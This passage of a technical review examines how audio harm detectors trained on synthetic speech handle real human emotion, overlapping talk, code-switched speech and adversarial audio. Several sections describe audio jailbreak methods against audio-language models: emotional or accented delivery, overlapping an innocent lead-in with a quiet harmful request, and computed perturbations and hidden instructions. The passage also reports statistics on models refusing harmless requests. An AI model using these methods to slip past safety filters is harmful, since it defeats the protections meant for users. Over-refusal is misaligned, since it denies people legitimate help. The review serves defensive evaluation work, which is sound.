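| RAVDESS, human | 77.88 | 22.12 |
| TESS, human | 99.64 | 15.00 |
| TESS, synthetic | 15.31 | 91.84 |

The copy trained on synthetic speech has a transfer gap of 34 percentage points on IEMOCAP and 77 on TESS, where guessing among the seven emotions would give about 14% accuracy. It missed every angry human clip in TESS, three-quarters of those in RAVDESS and half of those in IEMOCAP. That is a bad sign for any detector meant to learn angry abuse from synthetic speech. The copy may have had much less training data, since only about 4,000 synthetic clips passed the listening check, compared with 40,000 human ones. But it had clearly learned to recognise emotion in synthetic voices.

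The researchers also looked for the stage at which CosyVoice 2, the program used for Protect, loses the emotion. CosyVoice 2 first turns text into speech tokens, which are codes for short pieces of sound, and then turns the tokens into audio. A classifier recognised the emotion in 83.93% of real TESS recordings and in 84.07% of copies rebuilt from the recordings' tokens. When CosyVoice 2 generated the tokens from text, accuracy fell to about 30%, or 50% after listeners removed the unclear clips. Better sound quality alone is therefore unlikely to fix the problem. A developer with a few recordings of real anger might get better results by keeping the recordings' tokens and changing the speaker's voice than by generating angry speech from text, though nobody has tested this for harm detection.

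Training on both kinds of speech didn't solve the problem either. A classifier trained on a mixture recognised 78% of emotions in human recordings from CREMA-D, another acted collection. It recognised only 33% in synthetic versions of CREMA-D, even though its training data included other speech from the programs that generated them. It seems to have learned emotion separately for each kind of audio. If harm detectors learn in the same way, adding ordinary human speech to synthetic threats won't teach them to recognise human threats.

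Some detectors may hardly use tone. The same study found that two audio-language models, GPT-4o Audio and Qwen3-Omni, averaged 73.3% on recordings whose words hinted at the emotion, but only 19.6% on recordings in which actors said the same words with different emotions. An unnatural synthetic tone might not affect a harm detector built on such a model, but the detector would also miss a threat conveyed only by tone.

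### Word stress transfers better

Models can learn some features of delivery well from synthetic speech. In *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) studied sentences whose meaning depends on which word the speaker stresses. For example, stressing "your" in "I didn't take your book" suggests that the speaker took someone else's. They used OpenAI's text-to-speech software to generate about 17,000 clips of such sentences with different stresses, and fine-tuned the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio mainly on these clips.

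The model then chose between two meanings for each human recording. It was right for 86.2% of clips from a professional actor and 87.6% of clips from four other speakers, compared with 92.6% and 89.6% for human listeners. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 53.2% and 51.4%, little better than guessing. In *WHISTRESS*, Yosha, Shteyman and Adi (2025) had already trained a smaller model on synthetic speech to find stressed words. Its F1 scores were 88.3% and 83.5% on the same two sets of human recordings, but only 68.9% on a third set.

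One possible reason for the better transfer is that stress is relative. A stressed word is usually louder, longer or higher in pitch than its neighbours, so an oddity present throughout the clip has little effect. A sarcastic or menacing tone has no such reference point within the sentence. The test recordings were also clear, whereas most people in an argument aren't trying to make their emphasis easy to classify.

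Filtering the clips also helped. The software often stressed the wrong word or none at all, so Yosha and colleagues used the earlier stress detector to select about 4,500 clips that matched their labels. In a separate comparison, training on roughly this subset gave 79.3% accuracy on the actor's recordings, compared with 76.6% for all 17,000 clips. Harm-detector developers who generate speech in a threatening voice could likewise discard clips that don't sound threatening. However, the emotion study used human listeners to check its clips in this way, and its classifiers still transferred badly.

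### The same request in different moods

Tone can also affect a decision when it shouldn't. A request for help breaking into someone's phone is just as harmful in a cheerful voice as in an angry one. Several studies have tested whether audio-language models refuse such requests consistently across tones. Refusing a request requires a judgement similar to a detector's, though a refusal isn't the same as a label.

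In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used CosyVoice 2 to speak 520 harmful requests neutrally and in five emotions, with each emotion at three intensities. CosyVoice 2 imitated the delivery in clips of human actors, and at least three annotators had to agree on the emotion and intensity of each emotional clip. The table shows how often five of the ten models they tested gave an unsafe answer.

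| Model | Lowest rate (%) | Highest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN 13B | 70.77 (angry) | 81.03 (disgusted) |
| SALMONN 7B | 21.73 (fearful) | 34.23 (neutral) |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 3.14 (sad) | 8.01 (angry) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 (angry) | 4.81 (disgusted) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.13 (angry) | 0.38 (sad) |

The choice of model affected safety far more than the emotion did, and the riskiest emotion varied between models. Feng, Liu and colleagues conclude that most models were least safe at medium intensity, but their results clearly show this for only five out of ten. Some of those differences are also tiny, and for one model, medium and low intensity differed by only one request out of 520. The two largest effects don't fit the pattern. SALMONN 13B answered unsafely 72% of the time at medium disgust, compared with 88% at low and 83% at high. MiniCPM-o answered unsafely about 3.5% of the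 time at low and medium anger and 16.9% at high anger.

These results might not hold for people's real emotions. The emotion study found that a classifier trained on human speech had trouble classifying CosyVoice 2's emotional speech, even when listeners could hear the emotion clearly. An audio-language model may likewise react differently to synthetic and human anger.

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, also found large differences between models when they edited synthetic recordings of harmful requests. Adding laughter raised the rate of harmful answers by 23.2 percentage points for SALMONN 13B, but lowered it by 6.8 for MiniCPM-o and by 0.4 for GPT-4o Audio. They also examined the internal values of three models and found that each audio encoder's output grouped clips more by the type of edit than by what the speaker said. In Qwen2-Audio, the most robust of the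 three, later layers regrouped the clips by meaning. Many end-to-end harm detectors consist of a small classifier on an encoder, without these later layers, so a change of delivery could affect them more.

Delivery also affects false alarms. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures how often models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. Changing the voice from neutral to happy raised Gemini 2.5's refusal rate from 65.8% to 68.5% but lowered Qwen3-Omni's from 49.8% to 44.5%. Changing from a male to a female voice lowered Qwen3-Omni's rate by more, to 41.8%. A developer who tests with only one voice could get a misleading false positive rate.

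### A detector trained on actors meets synthetic voices

One study, *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026), tests an actual harm detector, but goes from real speech to synthetic, the reverse of most of the evidence. The detector, VoiceSHIELD, was trained on actors' studio recordings and used to screen synthetic requests to ten audio-language models. It cut the success rate of openly worded attacks from 17.6% to 0.4%. But when attackers could try 20 versions of a request, varying features such as language, accent, emotion, age and speaking rate, it cut their success rate only from 45.8% to 44.1%.

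This doesn't prove that accents and emotions defeat VoiceSHIELD. Its training clips were all in English, so the change of language may explain many of the misses. An attack also counted as successful if any one of the 20 versions worked. If each version had an independent 3% chance of working, at least one of the 20 would work 46% of the time, even if no accent or emotion helped.

Adding VoiceSHIELD raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 17.1% to 30.7%, so it must have blocked at least 13.6% of them. In its developers' own test, it had raised only one false alarm. The new requests were closer in subject to harmful ones than the safe requests in that test were, so wording shift probably explains part of the increase in false alarms. The change from human to synthetic voices may explain some of the rest.

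### "Natural" accents made by software

*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) compares "natural" and "synthetic" accents, but every voice came from the text-to-speech service TTSMaker. The "natural" voices were trained on accented English, such as Kenyan or Australian English. The "synthetic" voices were trained on another language, such as Japanese, and then used to read English. The paper reports that harmful requests succeeded 2.54% of the time in natural accents and 11.42% of the time in synthetic ones, on average across five audio-language models. Because the study used no human speech, this difference doesn't show whether models handle human and synthetic accents differently.

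The two groups also have no accents in common.

| "Natural" accent | Success rate (%) | "Synthetic" accent | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.10 | China | 2.78 |
| Philippines | 2.15 | India (Tamil) | 5.98 |
| Kenya | 2.35 | Korea | 13.13 |
| Australia | 2.40 | Spain | 14.11 |
| South Africa | 2.70 | Portugal | 15.73 |
| Singapore | 3.15 | Arabic | 18.65 |
| | | Japan | 19.33 |

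The Chinese voices fall within the range of the "natural" group, so using a voice trained on another language isn't enough to make attacks succeed. The published averages need correcting, but the large difference between the groups remains. The caption gives 2.92% for the natural accents, which is the average for only one of the five models. The table gives 2.54%, which includes a miscalculated average for another model. The individual results average 2.48%. The seven listed synthetic accents average 12.8%, not 11.42%. Roh and colleagues say elsewhere that they used eight, and the published average would fit if the missing accent had a success rate of about 1.7%.

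Unclear speech could explain that difference. A voice trained on Japanese may lack some English sounds, so a model might miss the word that should make it refuse but still recognize enough of the request to give a harmful answer. When Roh and colleagues added strong reverberation, which makes speech harder to understand, the success rate in both groups rose to about 35%. They report transcription errors only for the altered clips, not for the original accented ones, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

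A more useful test of harm detectors would compare Japanese speakers reading English requests with software imitating their accent on the same requests. If a detector missed more harmful requests in the synthetic speech, tests that use synthetic accents would exaggerate the danger from real ones. If it missed more in the human speech, training on synthetic accents would leave some speakers' threats undetected. The test should also include harmless requests, because a detector that catches every attack may still wrongly flag people for their accent.

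## Overlapping talk and mixed languages

Most synthetic training clips contain one voice reading one text in one language. In conversation, people talk over each other, and many bilingual speakers switch languages mid-sentence. Overlap is a serious problem for cascades. On recordings of office meetings, speech recognisers made about three times as many errors where speakers overlapped. Mixed languages seem easier to handle, because recognisers trained on synthetic Mandarin-English speech did nearly as well on real conversation as those trained on real recordings. However, the text-to-speech software that produced the synthetic speech had been trained on real conversations. No published study appears to have trained a harm detector on synthetic speech and tested it on natural overlap or natural language mixing.

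### What a second voice does to a detector

Suppose the man in the car asks how to get into his ex's phone while a passenger talks about dinner. A recogniser built for one speaker might merge the two voices and output "Tell me how to get into that Thai place". Or it might transcribe only the louder voice, which could leave the request out of the transcript.

Errors caused by interruptions are worse for a cascade than the same number of scattered errors, because an interruption can remove all the evidence at once. In An and colleagues' study, whole-clip labels held up despite a high error rate on hateful words, probably because the rest of the sentence usually still contained some evidence.

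An end-to-end detector works directly on audio, so overlapping voices can't garble a transcript. But if every training clip had a single voice, overlapping speech may be as far from the training data as road noise is. A detector that averages over the whole clip should handle a brief overlap, since most slices still contain one voice. It is more likely to fail when two people talk over each other for the whole clip.

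Overlap is common when several people share a room. *Scaling Multi-Talker ASR with Speaker-Agnostic Activity Streams* (2025) reports overlap in two collections of recorded meetings. In the AMI test recordings, two people speak at once 21.0% of the time, and three or more do so another 6.0% of the time. In the ICSI test recordings, the figures are 13.6% and 1.4%.

The amount of overlap a detector receives also depends on the microphones. A games platform that receives each player's audio separately can keep the players' voices apart, although a headset may still pick up a sibling or a television. A smart speaker picks up everyone in the room together.

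### Recognition errors when people talk at once

*Who Spoke What When?* (Tawara, Cornell and colleagues, 2026) tested three speech recognisers on real office meetings and dinner parties, and counted errors separately for overlapping and single-speaker segments. DiCoW first works out who is speaking when and then transcribes each person. VibeVoice does both tasks with one large language model. The third system, from the Japanese telecoms company NTT, uses several microphones to separate the voices.

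| Recordings | System | Single speaker, word error rate (%) | Overlapping, word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office meetings | DiCoW, one microphone | 7.8 | 29.0 |
| Office meetings | VibeVoice, one microphone | 13.5 | 44.3 |
| Office meetings | NTT, several microphones | 6.4 | 17.9 |
| Dinner parties | DiCoW, one microphone | 34.6 | 37.7 |
| Dinner parties | VibeVoice, one microphone | 51.5 | 78.4 |
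| Dinner parties | NTT, several microphones | 21.9 | 26.3 |

In the meetings, overlap multiplied the error rate by 2.8 to 3.7. At the dinner parties the difference was smaller, mainly because music, echo and distant microphones had already made single speakers hard to transcribe. In two-person interviews, the NTT system did slightly better on overlapping segments than on non-overlapping ones.

These rates partly overstate the problem for a harm detector because they count a word as wrong if the system assigns it to the wrong speaker or places it more than five seconds from its true time. A filter that only needs to know whether someone made a threat could still use that word. The rates may also understate the error rate for words spoken at the same time as someone else's. About 75% of the words in the office meetings fall in segments counted as overlapping, but people talk at the same time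 for only about 29% of the meetings, so those segments probably include many words spoken while nobody else was talking.

Tawara and colleagues found that VibeVoice often transcribed only the dominant speaker and dropped the others, especially short responses spoken entirely while someone else was talking. Losing "yeah" or "right" doesn't harm moderation, but a muttered threat is also short and quiet, and could be dropped in the same way.

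They also calculated an error rate that gives more weight to mistakes that change the meaning. Writing "it is not" for "it is lovely" gets one word in three wrong but counts as a 67% error on this measure. For the three systems in the table, the meaning-based rate across whole office meetings was a little over three-fifths of the ordinary rate, so many of the mistakes changed the meaning fairly little. Developers of cascades could use a similar measure to check whether overlapping talk makes the transcript lose the words their classifier needs.

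More recent results suggest that overlapping speech remains a problem. *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026) tested recognition of speech recorded through smart glasses. In two-person conversations, the average character error rate was 8.6% when at most 5% of the session overlapped and 14.2% when more than 15% did. In *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer*, Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026) report that a Greek company's commercial recogniser had a word error rate of 53.35% on overlapping speech. Letting three different models vote on each word lowered the rate to 37.87%.

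### SALMONN-Guard's test on overlapping speech

SALMONN-Guard is a harm detector trained specifically on overlapping speech, all of it synthetic. In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it from Qwen2.5-Omni, the same model OmniGuard was fine-tuned from.

To make the overlapping test clips, the researchers took harmful texts from written collections and had GPT-4o write an innocent lead-in for each, such as a novelist explaining that a scene takes place in a chemistry lab. They converted both parts to speech with the program ChatTTS, made the harmful part less prominent, and joined the two with some overlap. The table shows the results on 400 such clips and on 400 harmless ones.

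| System | Harmful overlapping clips missed (%) | Harmless clips flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-Guard | 12.93 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.25 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 73.00 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, before fine-tuning | 99.78 | 1.25 |

One model missed almost every clip before fine-tuning and caught about 87% of them afterward, with a margin of error of about three points. The general models had to answer questions such as whether a clip was suitable for a five-year-old, so their scores may partly reflect how they interpreted the question. Two human listeners, one of them an author of the study, did better than any of the models. Each heard 25 clips, and they noticed the harmful content in 25 and 24 of them.

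Yang and colleagues did not test SALMONN-Guard on people actually talking over each other. In the settings they compared, the two voices overlapped for only a fraction of a second, so most of each harmful request probably had no competing voice. The detector may therefore have learned to detect a quiet request after an innocent one, which is useful against this attack but different from following two people in an argument.

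The harmless clips could also make the task easier than it looks. Yang and colleagues don't say whether these clips contain overlapping voices. If they don't, a detector could reach the same scores by flagging every clip in which one voice fades into another, and it would raise false alarms in any lively conversation. About 78% of the harmful training clips contained overlapping speech, so the detector had many chances to learn this shortcut. Testing it on harmless clips with overlapping speech would show whether it learned to do this.

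Some harm also emerges over several turns without any overlap. In a second test, GPT-4o rewrote harmful instructions as conversations between two people, and ChatTTS converted them to speech. Each recording came with a written question that looked harmless, such as how to make the device the speakers had mentioned. SALMONN-Guard failed to refuse in 14.08% of cases, but it gave a harmful answer in only 2.15%. In the other 11.93%, it misunderstood the question or gave an irrelevant answer. Those errors would still be a problem for a filter that must decide whether to block a conversation.

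### AudioGuard's noise test had no second speaker

Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard under "noisy-overlap corruption", mixing one of ten background noise recordings into each synthetic clip at a random point, but they didn't add another talker. AudioGuard's accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.793, so its errors rose by about 23%. Gemini 3's accuracy barely changed, from 0.357 to 0.355, but it was already much lower.

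The traffic noise result can't be used to predict how AudioGuard handles interruptions. A speech recogniser might mix a passenger's remark into the speaker's sentence, but it is unlikely to do this with traffic noise, which contains no words. A second voice could also confuse SoundGuard, the part of AudioGuard that identifies speakers, particularly if an adult talks over a child. The published score combines speaker and content, so it doesn't show which of the two the noise affected.

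### Mixing two recordings is not an interruption

Adding a second synthetic talker would make the test better, but it would still leave out how people react to each other. When someone interrupts, the first speaker may stop mid-word, speak louder, or start the sentence again. The interrupter often waits for a likely pause and may be responding to what the first speaker has just said. If software lays one finished clip over another, neither voice responds to the other.

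Artificial overlap could be either harder or easier to handle than real overlap. People usually give way after a moment, whereas two mixed clips can overlap for several seconds. But real speakers who refuse to give way may shout and leave sentences unfinished, and threats are probably more common in such arguments than in polite meetings.

Training data that imitates a whole conversation seems to help speech recognisers. *Generating Data with Text-to-Speech and Large-Language Models for Conversational Speech Recognition* (2024) describes a system in which a language model writes a dialogue and TTS software built for several speakers voices it. Training on these dialogues worked significantly better for recognising telephone calls and distant speakers than training on mixtures of unrelated, non-conversational recordings. *Efficient ASR Training with Conversations that Never Happened* (2026)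 also reports consistent improvements for Hungarian conversation from scripts written by several language models. A developer of harm detectors could generate arguments in the same way, although the script would still set the timing of interruptions in advance.

Harmless real conversation can also be useful in training. Petrocheilos and colleagues tried to stop their speech recogniser from getting worse at noisy English while they trained it on more noisy Greek speech. Adding 835 hours of clean studio English didn't help, but adding 577 hours of noisy, overlapping, meeting-style English did. If the same holds for harm detection, a developer might gain more from ordinary meetings, labelled harmless, than from a much larger set of clean recordings. They would also need to add harmful clips with similar overlap and noise, or the detector could learn to treat noisy, overlapping speech as safe.

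Researchers could measure the effect of people's reactions to each other by recording pairs of volunteers acting out arguments that contain scripted threats. The volunteers would be free to interrupt, and each would wear a separate microphone. Playing the two tracks together would reproduce the real overlap. Shifting one track by a few seconds would keep the same voices and words, but each person's reactions would no longer line up with what the other had said. If both versions contained about the same amount of overlap, the difference in the detector's miss rate would show how much tests on artificial mixtures can mislead.

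### Several languages, or two in one sentence

A multilingual detector handles more than one language, but each clip may contain only one. Code-switched speech moves between languages, often within a sentence. For example, a man might say in Hindi and English, "Meri wife ka phone unlock karna hai, without her knowing" ("I need to unlock my wife's phone, without her knowing"). If a speech recogniser set to Hindi garbles the last three words, the rest could pass for a husband helping his wife. A detector could do well on separate Hindi and English tests and still miss this request.

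AudioGuard's language test covers only the first kind. Kang and colleagues trained its transcript classifier, TextGuard, only on English. They translated 1,350 examples into each of 16 other languages with Google Translate and converted the translations to speech with TTS software. The table shows F1 for some of these languages, before and after the English training.

| Language | Before training | After training |
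|---|---|---|
| English | 0.657 | 0.862 |
| French | 0.547 | 0.692 |
| Mandarin | 0.462 | 0.621 |
| Hindi | 0.415 | 0.562 |

Training in English improved scores in all 17 languages, but Hindi still scored lowest. It scored 63% as high as English before training and 65% as high afterwards, so most of the gap existed before the English-only training. The gap could come from the underlying language model, the translations, the synthetic Hindi voices or the recogniser, and the test doesn't separate these causes. Machine translation also tends to produce complete sentences in one language, unlike the way bilingual people often talk.

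Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) found in *SpeechJBB* that, even with synthetic speech, audio-language models refused harmful requests less often on average when the requests mixed two languages.

### Recognisers trained on synthetic mixed speech

The best evidence on transfer comes from speech recognition. In *Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation*, Yeo, Hu and colleagues (2026) used SEAME, a collection of unscripted conversations in which people from Singapore and Malaysia mix Mandarin and English. They fine-tuned the text-to-speech model CosyVoice 2 on SEAME and had it read the transcripts aloud in the original speakers' voices or in others. They then fine-tuned copies of the recogniser Whisper on real speech, synthetic speech or both. The table shows error rates on two sets of real conversations, one mostly Mandarin and the other mostly English.

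| Training speech | Mostly Mandarin (%) | Mostly English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours real | 12.1 | 17.8 |
| 100 hours synthetic, original voices | 12.5 | 18.6 |
| 100 hours synthetic, other voices | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| 200 hours synthetic, other voices | 12.2 | 18.5 |
| 100 hours real and 100 synthetic, other voices | 10.1 | 16.0 |

With the original voices, replacing real speech with synthetic speech raised the error rate by only 3% to 4% in relative terms, much less than in the earlier recognition experiments. But the conditions were unusually favorable, because the words came from real conversations, the TTS model had been trained on recordings of the same kind, and Whisper had already been trained on about 680,000 hours of speech.

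Yeo, Hu and colleagues attribute the gain from mixing real and synthetic speech to a greater variety of speakers. The results don't fully fit that explanation, because a recogniser trained on 100 hours of synthetic speech alone did much worse when that speech used new voices instead of the original ones. The new voices may have reproduced conversational speech less accurately, and so helped only when real recordings compensated for their errors.

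Synthetic speech was much better training data when the TTS model had learned from more real speech. A smaller version of Whisper had an error rate of 13.4% on the mostly Mandarin set when trained on real speech. When trained on synthetic speech, its error rate was 21.8% if the TTS model had learned from 10 hours of SEAME, 15.2% with 50 hours and 13.8% with 100 hours. An automatic naturalness score rose only from 2.9 to 3.2 over the same range, so a developer who judged the TTS model by that score would have missed most of the improvement.

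A second experiment is closer to the situation of a developer who has no suitable recordings. Yeo, Hu and colleagues generated speech from the transcripts of ASCEND, a collection of Mandarin-English conversations from Hong Kong, trained recognisers on it, and tested them on real ASCEND speech. Training on speech from CosyVoice 2 without extra training gave an error rate of 25.2%, compared with 17.8% for training on real speech. When CosyVoice 2 was first trained on SEAME, the error rate fell to 19.1%, closing about four-fifths of the gap.

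This suggests that a developer of harm detectors could use recordings of harmless conversations to teach a TTS model to switch languages, then have it speak harmful sentences. The harmful sentences would still need to mix languages naturally, which ASCEND's transcripts did because people had actually said them.

### When the software switches language badly

Ordinary TTS software can get the switch between languages wrong. *Improving Code-Switching ASR with Code-Mixing Guided Synthetic Speech* (Yeo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a Mandarin speaker uses the English words "too long". After the fine-tuned CosyVoice 2 spoke the sentence, a recogniser wrote "two" followed by the Chinese character for "dragon", which is pronounced *lóng*. If a slur or drug name changed in the same way, the clip would still be labelled "harmful" but would no longer contain the harmful word.

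To reduce such errors, they measured how much of each clip is not in its main language:

Mixing score = (total time − time in the main language) / total time

A four-second clip with three seconds of Mandarin and one of English scores 0.25. If the text-to-speech (TTS) model pronounces half of the English as Mandarin, the score falls to 0.125. The researchers generated several versions of each sentence and compared each version's score with the real recording's. They then trained the model to prefer versions that scored close to the real recording, were easy to recognise and sounded natural.

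Adding 100 hours of the improved speech to 100 real hours lowered Whisper's error rates to 8.9% and 14.2%, compared with 10.1% and 16.0% for ordinary synthetic speech. Without the mixing score, the method reached only 9.6% and 15.1%. The score can't catch every mistake, because a clip with the right amount of English in the wrong places would score perfectly.

Older software may have produced less useful synthetic speech. The review *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes one study in which synthetic Hindi-English speech helped cut word error rates by up to five points and another in which synthetic Mandarin-English speech gave mixed results.

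### Abuse in real multilingual and mixed speech

The closest thing to a real test set for harm in mixed-language speech comes from YouTube. In *ToxVidLM*, Maity, Poornash and colleagues (2024) collected 4,021 Hindi-English utterances from web series and comic "roast" videos and had students label them as toxic or not. About 68% of the words are Hindi. They trained all their detectors on real speech from this collection.

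| Information used | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Audio only | 76.18 |
| Transcript only | 86.98 |
| Both, combined by a simple method | 87.26 |
| Both, combined by ToxVidLM | 92.64 |

The transcripts appear to have a clear advantage, but Maity and colleagues corrected Whisper's output by hand. A deployed cascade would have to use uncorrected transcripts, so the gap between text and audio would probably be smaller. The researchers also split the utterances at random and don't mention keeping each video in a single set, so the training data may include some of the test speakers. Many of the speakers are performers, and the labels cover only explicit toxicity.

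Gupta, Sharon and colleagues (2022) describe a less polished collection in *ADIMA*, with 11,775 recordings from 6,446 users in ten Indian languages. They note that speech recognisers often struggle with swear words because these are rare in training data and people don't always pronounce them clearly. The collection was not designed to measure code-switching, but it does show how detectors perform when speech recognition is weak. In *Multilingual and Multimodal Abuse Detection* (2022), which tested detectors on ADIMA, those using audio and transcripts were about equally accurate in Hindi, at 79.1% and 78.9%. In Haryanvi, which has far fewer resources for speech recognition, the audio detector scored 79.5% and the transcript detector 69.4%. Combining words, sound and emotion raised accuracy to about 83% or more in both languages.

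An audio detector may not need an encoder trained on the language being spoken. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) used CLAP, an encoder trained on sounds paired with English descriptions. It left CLAP unchanged and trained small classifiers on ADIMA's real clips. F1 averaged 76.6% across the ten languages, and where a comparison existed, the scores were within about three points of the original ADIMA detectors. Leaving the test language out of training lowered scores only slightly on average.

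If the classifiers work across languages, they are probably using cues such as shouting or an angry tone as well as particular words. These cues should help detect real abuse in mixed speech, because an angry speaker still sounds angry after changing language. They are less promising for synthetic training, because models trained on synthetic anger do so badly on human voices. They also won't help detect a calm request to unlock someone's phone.

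Researchers could use the YouTube collection, as they could SynHate's files, to train one detector on real clips and another on synthetic versions of the same clips, then test both on real audio from unseen videos. They could repeat the test with a TTS model adapted to harmless Hindi-English conversation to see whether the gain that Yeo, Hu and colleagues found for speech recognition also applies to harm detection.

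### DhvaniGuard: training text without recordings

Language models now write much of the text that synthetic speech reads aloud. In *DhvaniGuard v0*, speedsharma presents DhvaniGuard, a classifier for prompt injection against Indian voice agents. It was trained on attacks and harmless bank and telecom requests that language models wrote in 15 Indian languages and mixed styles. It reads only transcripts, so it would serve as the second half of a cascade.

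DhvaniGuard's model card compares it with a popular classifier trained on English. Both caught every attack, but the English classifier also flagged every harmless request in Hindi or Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) and 25% of those in English. DhvaniGuard flagged none of the harmless requests.

Perfect scores on clean text are weak evidence of how well a classifier will work on phone calls. The developer calls DhvaniGuard "not yet production-hardened" and warns that real traffic contains recognition errors, accents and attack phrasings that the classifier hasn't seen. The card also doesn't give the number of test requests. If 50 of them were harmless requests in Hinglish, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6% even with no false alarms in the test (three divided by 50, a standard approximation for the upper 95% limit).

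A recogniser may transcribe mixed-language speech in more than one script. For example, it may write the Hinglish phrase "phone unlock karna hai" in Latin letters, in the Devanagari script used for Hindi, or in a mixture of the two. Clean training text can hide this variation, since a language model asked to write Hinglish might consistently use Latin letters. Running the intended recogniser on real mixed-language conversations, even harmless ones, would show which spellings the classifier needs to handle.

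## Deliberately altered audio

Accents, road noise and interruptions make harmful speech harder to detect by accident, but an attacker can also compute a faint change to the sound that makes one particular model fail. Training on more voices and noise may not help, because such a change might almost never occur at random. AudioGuard, which classifies a transcript, recognised every request in one collection of altered audio as harmful, probably because the words were still clear. However, the attacks in that collection targeted AI systems that answer requests, not AudioGuard. Studies of altered harmful requests have also relied on synthetic speech, and none of those described here reports playing the audio aloud in a room.

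### Why random noise misses the worst case

Suppose a detector f labels a clip x whose correct label is y, and the loss L measures how wrong its output is. A test with random noise estimates the average loss:

Average loss = E[L(f(x + δ), y)], where δ is random noise

An attacker looks for the most damaging change within a limit:

Worst-case loss = max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed, often chosen so that listeners barely notice the change. If the random noise stays within the same limit, the average loss can't exceed the worst-case loss. But it can be far lower, because a few changes that cause a large loss hardly affect an average over billions that don't.

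A detector with only two inputs shows how this happens. It calculates a score from two measurements of the sound and labels the clip harmful if the score is above zero:

Score = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6

A threat with measurements (1, 1) scores 1, so the detector catches it. If random noise moves the measurements a distance of 0.25, the score falls below zero only when the direction is within about 37 degrees of the worst one, which happens about 20% of the time. An attacker who knows the formula can move them the same distance in the worst direction by subtracting 0.15 from the first measurement and 0.20 from the second. The score is then −0.25, and the detector misses the threat every time.

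The gap between random noise and the attacker's change widens with more measurements. If the starting score and the overall length of the weight vector stay the same, random noise of this size causes a miss 10% of the time with three measurements and 0.16% of the time with ten. One second of speech audio typically has 16,000 samples. With that many measurements, random noise would almost never cause a miss, but the attacker's change would still work every time.

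Real models aren't linear, but Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, found the same pattern in the audio-language models Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. They used text-to-speech software to speak 246 harmful questions, and neither model complied with any of them, with or without random noise. When the researchers used full access to each model to compute a perturbation, Qwen2-Audio complied 79% of the time and LLaMA-Omni 92%, although some of these answers ended with a refusal. No failures in 246 trials would normally suggest a true failure rate below about 1.2%, which is a fair estimate for random noise but doesn't measure the risk from an attacker.

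The perturbation can also be very quiet. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) attacked models with perturbations that had less than a hundred-thousandth of the speech's power. Even the faintest background noise in Protect's training clips was about a thousand times stronger, relative to the speech. The attack depends on the perturbation's exact shape, so training a detector on louder noise doesn't necessarily prepare it for the attack.

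An attacker who can't see inside a model can still try many ordinary changes to the audio and keep whichever works. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues made 20 versions of each synthetic request with changes such as altering its pitch or speed, adding echo, or compressing the audio. Across ten audio-language models, the average success rate was 7.1% for a single unaltered clip and 22.3% when success with any of the 20 versions counted. The worst result from 20 random changes is a better guide to an attack than the average result, but the true worst case can still be much worse.

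### Why a transcript can expose the attack

When Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard on the AdvWave collection of adversarial perturbations, it classified the words correctly in every clip. Its score for words and sounds together was 95.3%, so all its errors must have involved the speaker or other sounds.

How these attacks work may explain the perfect score on words. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvWave as adding a stretch of noise after the spoken request. The noise pushes an audio-language model into answering, but the request remains intelligible. If someone altered the car passenger's request this way, Whisper could still transcribe it as "Tell me how to get into my ex's phone without her knowing". The noise can affect AudioGuard's text classifier only by changing that transcript.

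AudioGuard's perfect score on this test doesn't show that it would withstand an attack aimed at it. Gemini 3 also judged the words correctly in every clip, and GPT-Audio did so in 98.8%, so the test was easy for strong models even without a separate transcript. Audio Flamingo 3, a weaker model, was correct on only 32.2%. Kang and colleagues describe the collection only as attacks. If it contains no harmless clips, a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%.

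To defeat AudioGuard, an attacker would have to make Whisper produce a harmless-looking transcript while the protected model still followed the harmful request. Doing both should be harder than doing either alone, but this test can't show how much harder.

### When the transcript and the model diverge

A transcript gives no protection if the speech recogniser and the protected model interpret the same sound differently. A clip might sound like a question about the weather and be transcribed as one, while a hidden signal leads an audio-language model to act on a harmful request. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues describe published attacks that embed harmful instructions in harmless audio. Even a perfect text classifier would let such a clip through, because the transcript contains nothing harmful.

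A harm detector and the audio-language model it protects should agree more often if they use the same encoder. Many audio-language models already use Whisper's encoder, and AudioGuard uses Whisper for its transcripts. But a shared encoder might also let an attacker mislead both systems with a single perturbation.

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes two defences that compare transcripts. One compares the transcripts that several recognisers produce from the same clip, and the other compares the transcript of a whole clip with transcripts of its parts. The first can reveal an attack because a perturbation computed for one recogniser may not produce the same wrong words in another.

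However, recognisers also disagree on ordinary speech. In An and colleagues' study, WhisperX made about twice as many errors on human voices as on synthetic ones. If a developer uses synthetic clips to decide how much disagreement is suspicious, the system could flag many unaltered recordings of real people.

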